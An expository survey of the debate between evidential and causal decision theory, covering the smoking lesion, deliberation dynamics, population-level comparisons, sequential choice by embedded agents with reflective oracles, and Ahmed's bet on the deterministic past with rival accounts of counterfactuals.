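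David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if such an agent must know itself, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents too. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant makes a similar distinction. He says ideal Bayesian reasoners "get the tickle defense", but all actual agents have "weird non-Bayesian epistemics". He regards EDT as correct for an ideal reasoner and CDT as an uglier theory that gives the same answers in ideal conditions. But an agent embedded in the world is never in ideal conditions, and he thinks CDT's structure is better suited to getting the right answer without them.

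### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

Even if an agent has full access to its attitudes, it remains to be explained how the correlation between act and lesion disappears for that agent. Brian Skyrms modelled the process and found that it could stop before the correlation was gone. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) presents Skyrms's argument as it applies to Newcomb's problem, and the argument also applies to the smoking figures.

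Let p be the agent's current probability that it will smoke. Under Skyrms's law of motion, p rises when smoking has the higher evidential expected utility, falls when abstaining has the higher, and stays constant when the two are equal. Let g be the probability of the lesion given smoking minus its probability given abstaining. The advantage of smoking is then 5 − 100g, so EDT favours abstaining when g exceeds 0.05.

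Skyrms represented growing self-knowledge by letting the gap shrink continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. Suppose g = 2.25p(1 − p), which gives the table's gap of 0.5625 when the agent is evenly divided. An agent that starts there leans towards abstaining, and the gap shrinks as it grows more confident of abstaining. When the gap reaches 0.05, at p ≈ 0.023, the two acts tie and deliberation stops, with the agent almost sure to abstain. Only an agent that starts more than about 97.7% confident of smoking will become certain to smoke.

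Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which would push the agent out of its indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds an attitude not reflected in the agent's preferences, so the result is a new decision theory rather than a reconciliation of the old ones.

In Huttegger's own solution, the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks as deliberation continues, whatever probability p the agent gives to smoking. The agent may lean towards abstaining at first, but once the gap falls below 0.05, smoking becomes the better act, and p stops falling and rises to 1. Deliberation continues even when the acts are tied, because he sees no reason why a rational agent should stop while its act still correlates with something it cares about.

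In the model, any further shrinking of the gap at the tie breaks Skyrms's deadlock. But Huttegger assumes that the correlation fades and does not derive this from anything the agent learns. He also accepts that the gap may remain if the agent believes that hidden factors influence its choice, or that a predictor understands its decisions better than it does. Such an agent lacks what he calls integrity, because it does not expect its choice to depend only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses. He concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only for agents that do not expect to be fully effective.

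That exception is large if the agent is a physical thing with causes it cannot inspect. Abram Demski draws much the same boundary in the exchange with Garrabrant. He says an EDT agent that learns from experience will take both boxes when Newcomb's predictor knows no more about the agent's act than the agent does, and one box when the predictor knows more.

Khan finds another limit in the Death in Damascus problem. Death, a reliable predictor, will wait for Tereza tomorrow in whichever city he expects her to be in. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1. Under ordinary EDT, she should stay, since Death will probably find her in either city and staying avoids that reduction. Under some deliberative versions of CDT, she should use a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474.

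Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so she is indifferent when x + y = 0.9. If x and y approach each other at equal speed, their sum never changes. Starting from x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, the sum remains 1, which is above 0.9, so Huttegger's process makes her certain to stay. To reach 0.474, deliberation would have to follow one particular route at particular speeds. In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the route does not matter because one act is better in every state once the correlation is gone.

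### Imposing a decision theory on a population

These arguments concern what an agent can know about itself. In June 2026 the statistician Arvid Sjölander approached the lesion from outside, asking which theory would do best if a whole population adopted it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He begins with four structural equations:

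```
lesion:   G := f_G(ε_G)
smoking:  A := f_A(G, ε_A)
cancer:   Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)
utility:  U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)
```

Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term ε, which stands for all other influences on it. The sign := means that causation runs from right to left. Sjölander leaves the functions unspecified but requires the error terms to be independent, so any further common cause of smoking and cancer needs its own variable.

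Once all four error terms have values, the equations determine whether the person has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, and what the person's utility is. Sjölander therefore identifies an agent with one setting of the error terms, and a population with a probability distribution over such settings. To suppose that an agent acts differently, he replaces the equation for A with a fixed value a and leaves the error terms unchanged. The result is U(a, ε), the utility that the same agent would have had. The agent keeps its lesion and its past, and the change violates only the law that produced its act, much as in Lewis's account of miracles.

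Two more variables describe how the agent decides. M is its subjective model of the world, and D is the decision theory it follows. An EDT agent uses M to calculate E(U | A = a), the average utility of people who perform act a, and chooses the act with the highest value. A CDT agent does the same with E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone were made to perform a.

For both kinds of agent, D and M completely determine the act. If the lesion influences neither of them, it can affect smoking only through people who follow some other theory. This is close to Eells's premise, expressed as missing arrows in a causal graph. Sjölander allows those arrows to be added, which would again let the lesion work through the agent's beliefs or its choice of theory.

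He then introduces a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which an agent should maximise its expectation of its own utility U(a, ε), whereas CDT as he defines it uses the population average. If an agent's expectation is correct, it equals the true value of U(a, ε), so the causal and evidential quantities are the same for an individual agent.

To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could impose one on everybody through education or regulation. The measure of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility if D were set to d for the whole population. His results rest on two assumptions:

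- **Correct models.** EDT agents know the true E(U | A = a), CDT agents know the true E(U(a)), and each PDT agent knows the true value of its own U(a, ε).
- **No direct effect.** A decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to.

Under the first assumption, EDT and CDT each lead all agents to the same act, since everyone consults the same averages. Under both assumptions, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT, and that PDT does at least as well as any theory. The result for PDT holds because each PDT agent obtains the highest utility available to it, so no other way of assigning acts to people can produce a higher average.

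Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the right act and 0 from the wrong one. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and the average utility would be 0.6. Under PDT, each person would do what is good for them, and the average would be 1.

PDT agents have this advantage because, under the first assumption, each knows exactly how every act would turn out for it, while CDT agents know only averages. A CDT agent with the same knowledge would make the same choices. Lewis's version of CDT lets it use that knowledge, because his dependency hypotheses already concern the agent's own acts. In the original lesion case, where smoking is harmless and everyone likes it, PDT and CDT both recommend smoking and do equally well.

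The comparison with EDT also depends on what the agents count as evidence. The correlation they rely on between smoking and the lesion comes from the population before the policy. After the policy they all choose alike, so that correlation no longer describes them. An evidential theorist who accepts the tickle defence would expect agents who knew this to stop treating their act as a symptom.

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, since the theory then affects the contents of the box directly. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander finds that CDT does better if Δ is below the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, and that EDT does better if Δ is above it. For prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this ratio is 0.001. The measure thus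 favours CDT for the lesion, since teaching people a different theory does not change who has one, but it can favour EDT for Newcomb's problem, where the teaching may change what the predictor detects.

### Leaving a system alone

Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that evidential theorists who use the tickle defence are imitating causal reasoning. The tickle lies on the causal path from gene to smoking, so conditioning on it removes the misleading correlation just as conditioning on the gene would. Vassend argues that this method cannot handle some ordinary inferences.

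Your computer works well but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, and Vassend thinks that you can infer this from two claims. Leaving it alone will not change the probability that it works, and any attempt to repair it will lower that probability. Let E be the event that it works, A₃ the act of leaving it alone, and A₁ and A₂ two ways of interfering. In EDT's terms, the claims become

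P(E | A₃) = P(E), P(E | A₁) < P(E) and P(E | A₂) < P(E).

These cannot all hold if the agent gives the interfering acts any probability. P(E) is an average of the three conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the acts, and an average cannot equal its highest term when lower terms have some weight. Conditioning on common causes does not help, because the example has no relevant ones.

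CDT does not have this problem. In Vassend's model, the system works when a component X matches another component U. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either of two states and X normally matches it 90% of the time. Forcing X into a fixed state breaks its connection to U and reduces the probability of a match to 50%. Doing nothing leaves the causal graph and its probabilities unchanged, so the probability of a match stays at 90%.

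The proof has a gap. Vassend assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to agents' own acts would fit their other beliefs, not that agents make such an assignment. An assignment that gives A₃ probability 1 fits, and both claims can then be true. EDT usually cannot evaluate acts with probability zero, but Vassend treats conditional probabilities as basic, so they are defined even for these acts.

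EDT does not need this loophole to reach the right verdict. Let the agent give probability 0.8 to leaving the computer alone and 0.1 to each kind of interference. Then

P(E) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works from 0.82 to 0.9, and interfering lowers it to 0.5. Vassend considers this reply and thinks it has a significant drawback. He argues that an agent whose computer has worked 90% of the time should be able to adopt 0.9 as its prior probability that the computer works, without first considering its own likely actions.

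But the computer compiled that record while nobody was interfering with it. The record is therefore evidence for P(E | A₃), and the agent can set that probability to 0.9 directly. The agent can then compare this with how computers fare when untrained people try to repair them, which requires neither P(E) nor exact figures. Vassend warns that if evidential theorists may choose their conditional probabilities freely, they can copy CDT's and the dispute disappears. Here, though, the probabilities come from observed frequencies. He is right that EDT cannot directly express the idea that an act leaves a system undisturbed, but an agent can choose correctly without expressing it.

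Frequencies could still mislead the agent if people mostly attempted repairs on computers that were already failing. Repairs would then look more harmful than they are, for the same reason that smoking looks harmful in the lesion case. The agent could correct for this by comparing only computers in the same condition as its own, if it could tell what that condition was.

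## A sequence of choices by an agent inside its environment

The agents considered so far have made a single choice. An agent that makes a sequence of choices can treat its past acts and planned future acts as evidence, as well as the act it is considering. Everitt and colleagues extend their three-variable model to sequential choices and find that EDT splits into two theories, while CDT remains one.

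### The sequential model

At each step t the agent performs an act aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, an observation with utility u(eₜ). The hidden state s stays the same throughout, and the agent never observes it directly. Let hₜ be the history before step t, that is, all earlier acts and percepts in order. The agent's model of the world, μ, gives a hidden state together with n steps of history the probability

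μ(s, a₁e₁…aₙeₙ) = μ(s) ∏ᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢaᵢ).

In the causal graph, arrows run from s to every act and percept, and from each act and percept to all later ones. The factors μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour, including what it would do in situations it has not reached.

A policy π is a decision rule that assigns an act to every history. The agent lives for m steps and cares about its total utility over them. It could plan badly by counting on a later act that it will not want to perform when the time comes. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues calculate values backwards from the last step and require the policy to choose the best act at every history. The value of an act is

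V(hₜaₜ) = Σₑ p(e) [u(e) + V(hₜaₜe)],

where V(hₜaₜe) is the value of continuing with the policy after percept e, and is zero after step m. The theories differ in p(e), the probability of the next percept:

- Action-evidential theory conditions on the next act, so p(e) = μ(e | hₜaₜ).
- Policy-evidential theory also conditions on the rest of the policy, so p(e) = μ(e | hₜaₜ, πₜ₊₁:ₘ).
- Sequential causal theory intervenes on the next act, so p(e) = μ(e | hₜ, do(aₜ)).

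Conditioning on a policy here means conditioning on the event that all the agent's acts up to step m match that policy. The evidential theories agree when only one act remains, but they can disagree earlier because planned acts may also be evidence about the hidden state.

A causal agent could likewise intervene on its whole policy, but this would change nothing. Each intervention deletes the factor that links an act to the hidden state, so the later acts provide no information about it. The only later factors left are the probabilities of later percepts, which sum to one. In both cases

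p(e) = Σₛ μ(s | hₜ) μ(e | s, hₜaₜ).

Action-evidential theory uses the same formula with μ(s | hₜaₜ) in place of μ(s | hₜ).

### Acts that become evidence afterwards

The history hₜ contains the agent's past acts, so all three theories treat those acts as evidence. In the one-shot parasite case, a causal agent assigns probability 0.5 to having the parasite while deciding whether to pet the kitten, and 0.8 after petting it. If a cure costs 6 and the illness causes a loss of 10, the agent would plan beforehand to refuse the cure, but would accept it after petting the kitten.

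Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that this shift refutes CDT because it allows for sequences of choices in which a causal agent is certain to lose. The usual argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on his book, Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences.

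The shift also creates a problem inside the recursion. Suppose the parasite's symptoms appear one step after the choice about the kitten. When the causal agent evaluates petting, it counts the pleasure at the first step and the illness at the second. By the second step the imagined history already includes the petting, so the parasite has probability 0.8. Petting scores 1 − 8 = −7 and refraining −2, as under EDT, so the agent refrains. With immediate symptoms the scores are −4 and −5, and the agent pets the kitten. The delay alone reverses the choice, which no causal theorist should accept.

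One repair is to treat every planned act as an intervention until the agent has performed it. This restores the scores of −4 and −5, but it also brings back the agent that changes its mind about the cure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a causal agent that updates on its percepts but never on its acts. This agent keeps to its plans, but only by ignoring the evidence about itself in its past behaviour.

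### Newcomb's problem in two steps

Everitt and colleagues' own examples avoid this difficulty because the first act in them is no evidence about the hidden state. In the first example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is full with probability 0.5, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. The main policies have these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
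|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and is indifferent to looking. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because once they had seen the contents, their choice would no longer be evidence about the box and they would take the extra $1,000. Under policy-evidential theory, looking and then taking one box would be worth $990,000, since a policy of one-boxing whatever the agent sees is evidence that the box is full. But the agent would abandon this policy after looking, so the recursion excludes it. An action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed, and a policy-evidential agent up to $979,000.

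In the second example, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the agent signs, the predictor forecasts one-boxing and puts in the million. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $999,000, so every theory recommends one box, which leaves the agent with $700,000 after the price of the contract. The evidential agents don't sign, because they expect $990,000 from one-boxing without a contract. The causal agent signs, because it would otherwise take both boxes and expect only $501,000.

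The figure of 0.5 is odd because it comes from a model in which the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, although its policy is to take both. A causal agent that knows it will take both boxes should expect the predictor to have foreseen this. It would then assign probability 0.01 to the box being full and value refusal at $11,000, which makes the contract even more attractive.

### The parasite and the doctor

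In the sequential parasite case, half of all agents carry the parasite. The agent can first see a doctor, who removes any parasite at a cost of 4. A carrier that stays away falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent that stays away always meets one. Carriers pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and illness −10, and carriers that meet the kitten fall ill afterwards. Leike and Everitt published code that calculates all the values:

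| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay away, pet | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.40 |
| Stay away, don't pet | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

An agent that stays away falls ill immediately with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it meets a kitten instead, the probability that it has the parasite is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. A causal agent keeps this figure whether or not it considers petting, so it would pet the kitten. Staying away is then worth

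0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1 − 10/6) = −4.4,

and the doctor is the better choice.

An action-evidential agent would refrain from petting, which would lower the probability of the parasite to 1/21. But it can use this evidence only after meeting the kitten. At the start it still gives immediate illness probability 0.4, so staying away is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29,

and this agent also sees the doctor.

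A policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet as evidence from the beginning. In Everitt and colleagues' calculation, the plan reduces the probability of immediate illness to 10/31, or about 0.32. Staying away is then worth −110/31, about −3.55, and the agent does not see the doctor.

This result depends on a technical requirement that every history in the model contain two acts, even though an agent that falls ill immediately has nothing left to decide. The sick agent therefore gets a meaningless choice between two acts, each with probability 0.5. The policy specifies one of them, so only half of the sick agents match it, and conditioning on the policy halves the weight of immediate illness. Without the meaningless choice, every agent that fell ill immediately would match the policy, because it never met a kitten to pet. The probability of immediate illness would be 0.4/0.82, or about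 0.49, and staying away would be worth about −5.12, so the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that an agent might make rain seem less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rained. They answer that most such policies are not time consistent, since the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it was raining. This answer does not apply to a meaningless choice, where all acts are equally good.

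Their intended verdict still holds if the model includes the agent's disposition towards kittens as a separate variable. Suppose 80% of carriers and 20% of healthy agents are disposed to pet kittens, whether or not they ever meet one. A disposition not to pet them then lowers the probability of having the parasite to 0.2. Staying away is worth −2, and the agent has good evidential reason to avoid the doctor's fee.

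### Positive probability for every act

An agent cannot condition on an act to which its model gives probability zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require, for every hidden state s and every available act aₜ, that

if μ(hₜ | s) > 0, then μ(aₜ | s, hₜ) > 0.

This is why their predictor has to make mistakes. An agent that looks into the box could adopt the contrary policy of taking only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. With a perfect predictor, this policy would have probability zero, and policy-evidential theory could not assign it a value. With a 1% error rate, its value is $500,500.

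However, the agent's real policy is deterministic. It performs only one act after any given history, so a model that gives every act positive probability is wrong about the agent. Leike and Everitt write in the notes to their code that they want this uncertainty because an agent that knew what it was going to do could decide to do something else. They suggest treating the probabilities as partial information about the agent, or as beliefs that other agents hold about it. Everitt and colleagues accept the mismatch because they are studying planning rather than poor modelling, and assume the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent.

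This is a substantial assumption for EDT. As in Sjölander's population of EDT agents, the correlation that EDT's advice relies on disappears once everyone follows the advice. If all agents leave the kitten alone, half of those that refrain are carriers, not the 20% that the model predicts.

### Models that learn what the agent does

Meulemans and colleagues adopt action-evidential theory but weaken the requirement. Their agent has many hypotheses about the universe, each describing both the agent and its surroundings. Only the weighted mixture of these hypotheses has to give every history positive probability. One hypothesis may rule out the agent petting kittens, as long as another, such as one in which everything happens at random, allows it. If the mixture gives enough weight to the true universe, its predictions of the agent's acts converge to the agent's real policy, so the agent can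 deliberate without being permanently wrong about itself.

Making the mixture include the true universe is difficult, because that universe contains an agent that reasons with the mixture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what can happen when the mixture leaves it out. Wyeth and Hutter modify AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, so that it predicts its own acts as well as its percepts. Its acts are too complex for any of its hypotheses to generate. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the agent fails to learn even that its environment repeats each act back to it. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. They also show that the agent can learn any deterministic environment if its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

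Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem using reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle, and randomise where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with such an oracle can learn a computable rule, deterministic or probabilistic, for part of a sequence even when no computable process generates the rest. The result concerns only prediction, but it covers the kind of failure that Wyeth and Hutter found.

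An agent may choose badly even if it gives every act a positive probability. Suppose it gives probability 0.999 to a hypothesis in which it never pets kittens and 0.001 to one in which it acts at random. If it conditions on petting a kitten, the random hypothesis receives all the weight, so its expectations about petting depend entirely on a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, points out that an agent with a reflective oracle never has to divide by zero, but leaves open what happens as the probabilities of some acts approach zero.

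Wyeth also questions whether an agent should assume that it will carry out its plans. Everitt and colleagues admit that the environment might modify the agent so that it acts differently, but their recursions leave out this possibility. In Wyeth's alternative, the agent plans only its next act and predicts the later ones. It can learn, for example, that radiation in a certain room will make it malfunction. In an example that shows the disadvantage, an agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but it isn't sure that it would swim once it was in the water. It may therefore never jump in and never learn that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself would choose almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

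Everitt and colleagues also left open how to build a fully physicalistic theory, in which the agent's model of the world contains the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues provide one for an idealised case. Their agent is uncertain about its own algorithm, so it can consider different acts without logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a known computation gives a different output. Because the theory is evidential, it also does not require deciding which uncertainties belong in the hidden state. However, no computer could run this agent, and several such agents can predict one another correctly only if they all use the same oracle.

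## A bet on the past state of the world

When the hidden state determines what an agent will do, CDT still gives weight to combinations of state and act that cannot occur. Arif Ahmed built a bet around such combinations in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, later published as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. Billie has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it: the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause Suzie now to take Bet 2. Suzie must take one of two bets on P. She believes what Billie tells her and is certain that determinism is true.

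| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. Suzie cannot affect yesterday's state of the world, so CDT uses the same probability p for P when evaluating both bets. It scores Bet 1 at 11p − 1 and Bet 2 at 11p − 10, and so recommends Bet 1 whatever p is.

Yet if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance. EDT assigns the bets values of −1 and 1, so it recommends Bet 2. A bookmaker could take $1 from a causal theorist each time the theorist agreed to play.

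Nobody can win or lose $10, so one might object that the table is misleading. Without those two entries, CDT would also recommend Bet 2. Ahmed answers that CDT cannot drop them. Until Suzie knows what she will do, she gives P some probability above zero. Since P does not depend on her choice, this is also her probability that P would be true if she took Bet 1, so the $10 counts.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that never errs. Ahmed thinks the bet is a stronger objection to CDT, partly because everyone he tried it on, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them denied that CDT recommends anything else. He adds that many sensible people believe in determinism, whereas only a "space cadet" would believe in an unerring predictor.

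### A miracle or a different past

In the exact version of the case, Ahmed defines P so that it is independent of Suzie's choice. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. P refers to the actual laws even when we evaluate it in an imagined world with other laws, so whether it holds there depends only on the state of that world on that day.

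Suppose Suzie in fact lowers her hand. On Lewis's reading, the nearest world in which she raises it shares our past until a small miracle just before the choice, perhaps the firing of one extra neuron. P is still true in that world, and Suzie wins $10, but only because a law has failed. Ahmed shows that the same payoffs can be set out according to whether the actual laws hold:

| | Laws hold | Laws fail |
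|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

This table gives the same payoffs as the first at every world that is relevant on Lewis's reading. Bet 1 is therefore a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that they won't.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. He argues that if you had blinked once more than you did, history would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the blink. Our best deterministic theories allow this because their dynamics are continuous, so a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as we like for as long as we like. Small differences also tend to grow quickly. A roulette ball can land on any number given pasts that are almost exactly alike, and Dorr expects the firing of neurons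 to be similarly sensitive to small differences.

On this reading, if Suzie had raised her hand, the world 10 million years ago would have been in a very slightly different state that led to her raising it, and P would have been false. Gibbard and Harper's formula then scores Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, in agreement with EDT.

Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has devoted his career to defending a law that is both true and deterministic. Lewis's view implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred, the law would have been false, and Frank would have spent his career defending a false law. It also implies that Frank could stop regretting any foolish act by reflecting that if he had acted otherwise, his life's work would have been wrong.

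A defender of miracles can construct a mirror image of this case. Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history and the laws together entail that no glass stands on her lectern today. On Dorr's reading, if a glass had stood there, *her* career would have been devoted to a false claim. Dorr accepts this and finds it much less strange, since she chose to base her career on a claim about that particular lectern. The reply is fair, but Ahmed's bet is also a strange claim about one particular act, so it tests the two readings on the kind of case where our ordinary judgements are weakest.

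Defenders of Lewis might also object that Dorr makes the past depend on the present, which looks like backward causation. But Lewis's account also requires a short transition before the act, during which events would have gone differently. Dorr concludes that both sides must allow some backward counterfactual dependence that is not causation.

The difficulty remains even if we keep the laws fixed. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a bet with the same payoffs as Ahmed's, but on the proposition that the *actual* state of the world yesterday, together with whatever laws hold, determines that the agent takes Bet 2. If we suppose a different act while keeping the laws, this proposition keeps its truth value, because it still refers to the actual past. Bet 1 is again better by $9 in each column, yet whoever takes it loses $1. So causal theorists lose Ahmed's bet if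 they read counterfactuals as Lewis does, and Kment's if they read them as Dorr does.

How a change in the past affects Newcomb's problem depends on the size of the change. In Dorr's account, tiny differences grow in the agent's brain just before the decision and lead to a different choice, but they are too small to alter the predictor's forecast or the contents of the box. Taking both boxes therefore still yields $1,000 more, and Dorr recommends it. Full backtracking, as in Leong's lawful histories, changes the forecast too and leads to one-boxing. Ahmed mentions that following a theory with such counterfactuals would also win his bet, but he thinks the theory would not deserve to be called causal. Dorr's position becomes harder to maintain if the laws guarantee that the forecast is right. No lawful world then combines the same forecast with a different choice, so even a reading of the counterfactual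 that changes the past as little as possible has to change what is in the box.

### Reversible physics and the direction of interventions

Interventions change what comes after an act but not what came before. The deterministic theories of physics lack this asymmetry because, as Dorr explains, they are reversible. If the molecules of a gas can spread out from a corner of a room, then the laws also allow a history in which all their velocities are reversed and they gather in the corner.

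David Albert and Barry Loewer derive the direction of counterfactuals from statistical mechanics instead. They distinguish the exact state of every particle from the macrostate, which records only large-scale quantities such as temperature, pressure and density. To evaluate a counterfactual, they hold fixed the macrostate at the relevant time and the "Past Hypothesis", roughly the macrostate at the beginning of the universe. They need the Past Hypothesis because most exact states compatible with the present macrostate would, under the laws, have evolved from a past quite unlike ours.

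Dorr relies on a related conjecture that, given the present macrostate, future macrostates are almost independent of past ones. He thinks the success of statistical mechanics is good evidence for this. If the conjecture is true, a minute change in someone's brain can lead to a different act and a different large-scale future without changing the large-scale past. This looks like an intervention that affects only the future, but it doesn't violate any law or cut any causal link.

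This explains why CDT can usually treat the past as fixed. The contents of a Newcomb box are a large-scale fact, and so is almost everything else in the past that people care about. But P is about the exact state of the world. The statistical argument allows that state to vary with the act, and under determinism it has to vary. Two lawful histories can share the same large-scale past and still differ in whether P is true, so the argument supports Bet 2 and gives CDT no reason to hold P fixed. It doesn't help with Kment's twin bet, where the problem comes from holding the laws fixed.

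Albert and Loewer's method has problems even in ordinary cases. If Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces, the method makes it likely that Atlantis would never have existed had I raised my arm. Dorr avoids this by holding fixed the whole approximate past up to a time that depends on the context. Ahmed considers it arbitrary to combine Gibbard and Harper's formula with such counterfactuals, because the result no longer reflects the idea that one should ignore whatever one's act does not cause. Dorr replies that the formula never needed that idea, and that people who take both boxes can still explain their choice, as they naturally do, by saying what they would have got.

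### Whether Suzie has a choice

A causal theorist could instead deny that decision theory applies to Suzie. Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case cannot consistently think both acts are open to it. Sandgren and Williamson object that decision theory would then not apply to any choice by someone who believes in determinism, since determinism always leaves only one act compatible with the past and the laws.

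In James Joyce's more careful version, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain". These states do not settle the decision, so the person faces a real choice even if determinism is true. Suzie cannot describe her problem this way, because her payoffs depend on what the past determines. In Joyce's view, she is trying to find out what she will do, and the question of what she *should* do does not arise.

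Sandgren and Williamson see no reason why caring about such a proposition should take away a choice that the agent would otherwise have. They also describe a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts:

| | State 1 rules out A | State 2 rules out B | State 3 rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain possible in every state, so the agent has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. Joyce's reply therefore does not cover this case. If the states are equally likely, CDT assigns A an expected value of 33.3 and B and C 6.7 each, so it recommends A. This recommendation is badly wrong, because A pays 100 only in the state that rules it out. Anyone who takes A gets nothing, and anyone who takes B or C gets 10.

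Kment adds a case about agents who think determinism is very likely but not certain. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If agents have real choices only under indeterminism and should assume indeterminism when deliberating, they should bet on indeterminism to win the dollar, which seems absurd.

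Ahmed also replaces the deterministic laws with laws of chance, to answer anyone who rejects determinism to save CDT. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past that is true for 20% of people who take the first of two new bets and 80% of people who take the second. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, and the second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends the first because it is better by $2 whether or not Q is true. But people who take the first bet lose 20 cents on average, while people who take the second gain 20 cents.

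This version is less persuasive than the original. People who take the first bet sometimes win without any law failing, so the case is now an ordinary Newcomb problem with a predictor that is right 80% of the time. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in that problem has already accepted losing on average.

### Causation from the deliberator's standpoint

Another reply accepts that Suzie has a choice and says that P causally depends on it. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses Lewis's account of chance to reach a theory of this kind. Lewis held that beliefs about chance should normally guide our expectations, but he made an exception for someone who has direct information about the future, such as from a reliable crystal ball. If the ball shows a fair coin landing tails, you should bet on tails. Price thinks causal beliefs have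 the same kind of authority as beliefs about chance. They summarise what an agent should treat its act as evidence for, and have no further authority.

Price therefore proposes that B causally depends on A when an expert, reasoning from the position of an agent deciding whether to do A, would take A to change the probability of B. He accepts the tickle defence, so in his view the smoking lesion does not depend on the choice to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about the contents of the box, so the contents depend on it and CDT recommends taking one box. Suzie's choice is likewise conclusive evidence for her about whether P is true, so by Price's definition P depends on it and CDT recommends Bet 2.

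Ahmed had considered an earlier theory of this kind, by Peter Menzies and Price. He objects that if determinism is true, the theory makes every act a cause of each past event that determined it, and he thinks a theory with this consequence is no longer about causation. But he allows that readers who disagree may conclude that CDT survives and that everything we do influences the distant past.

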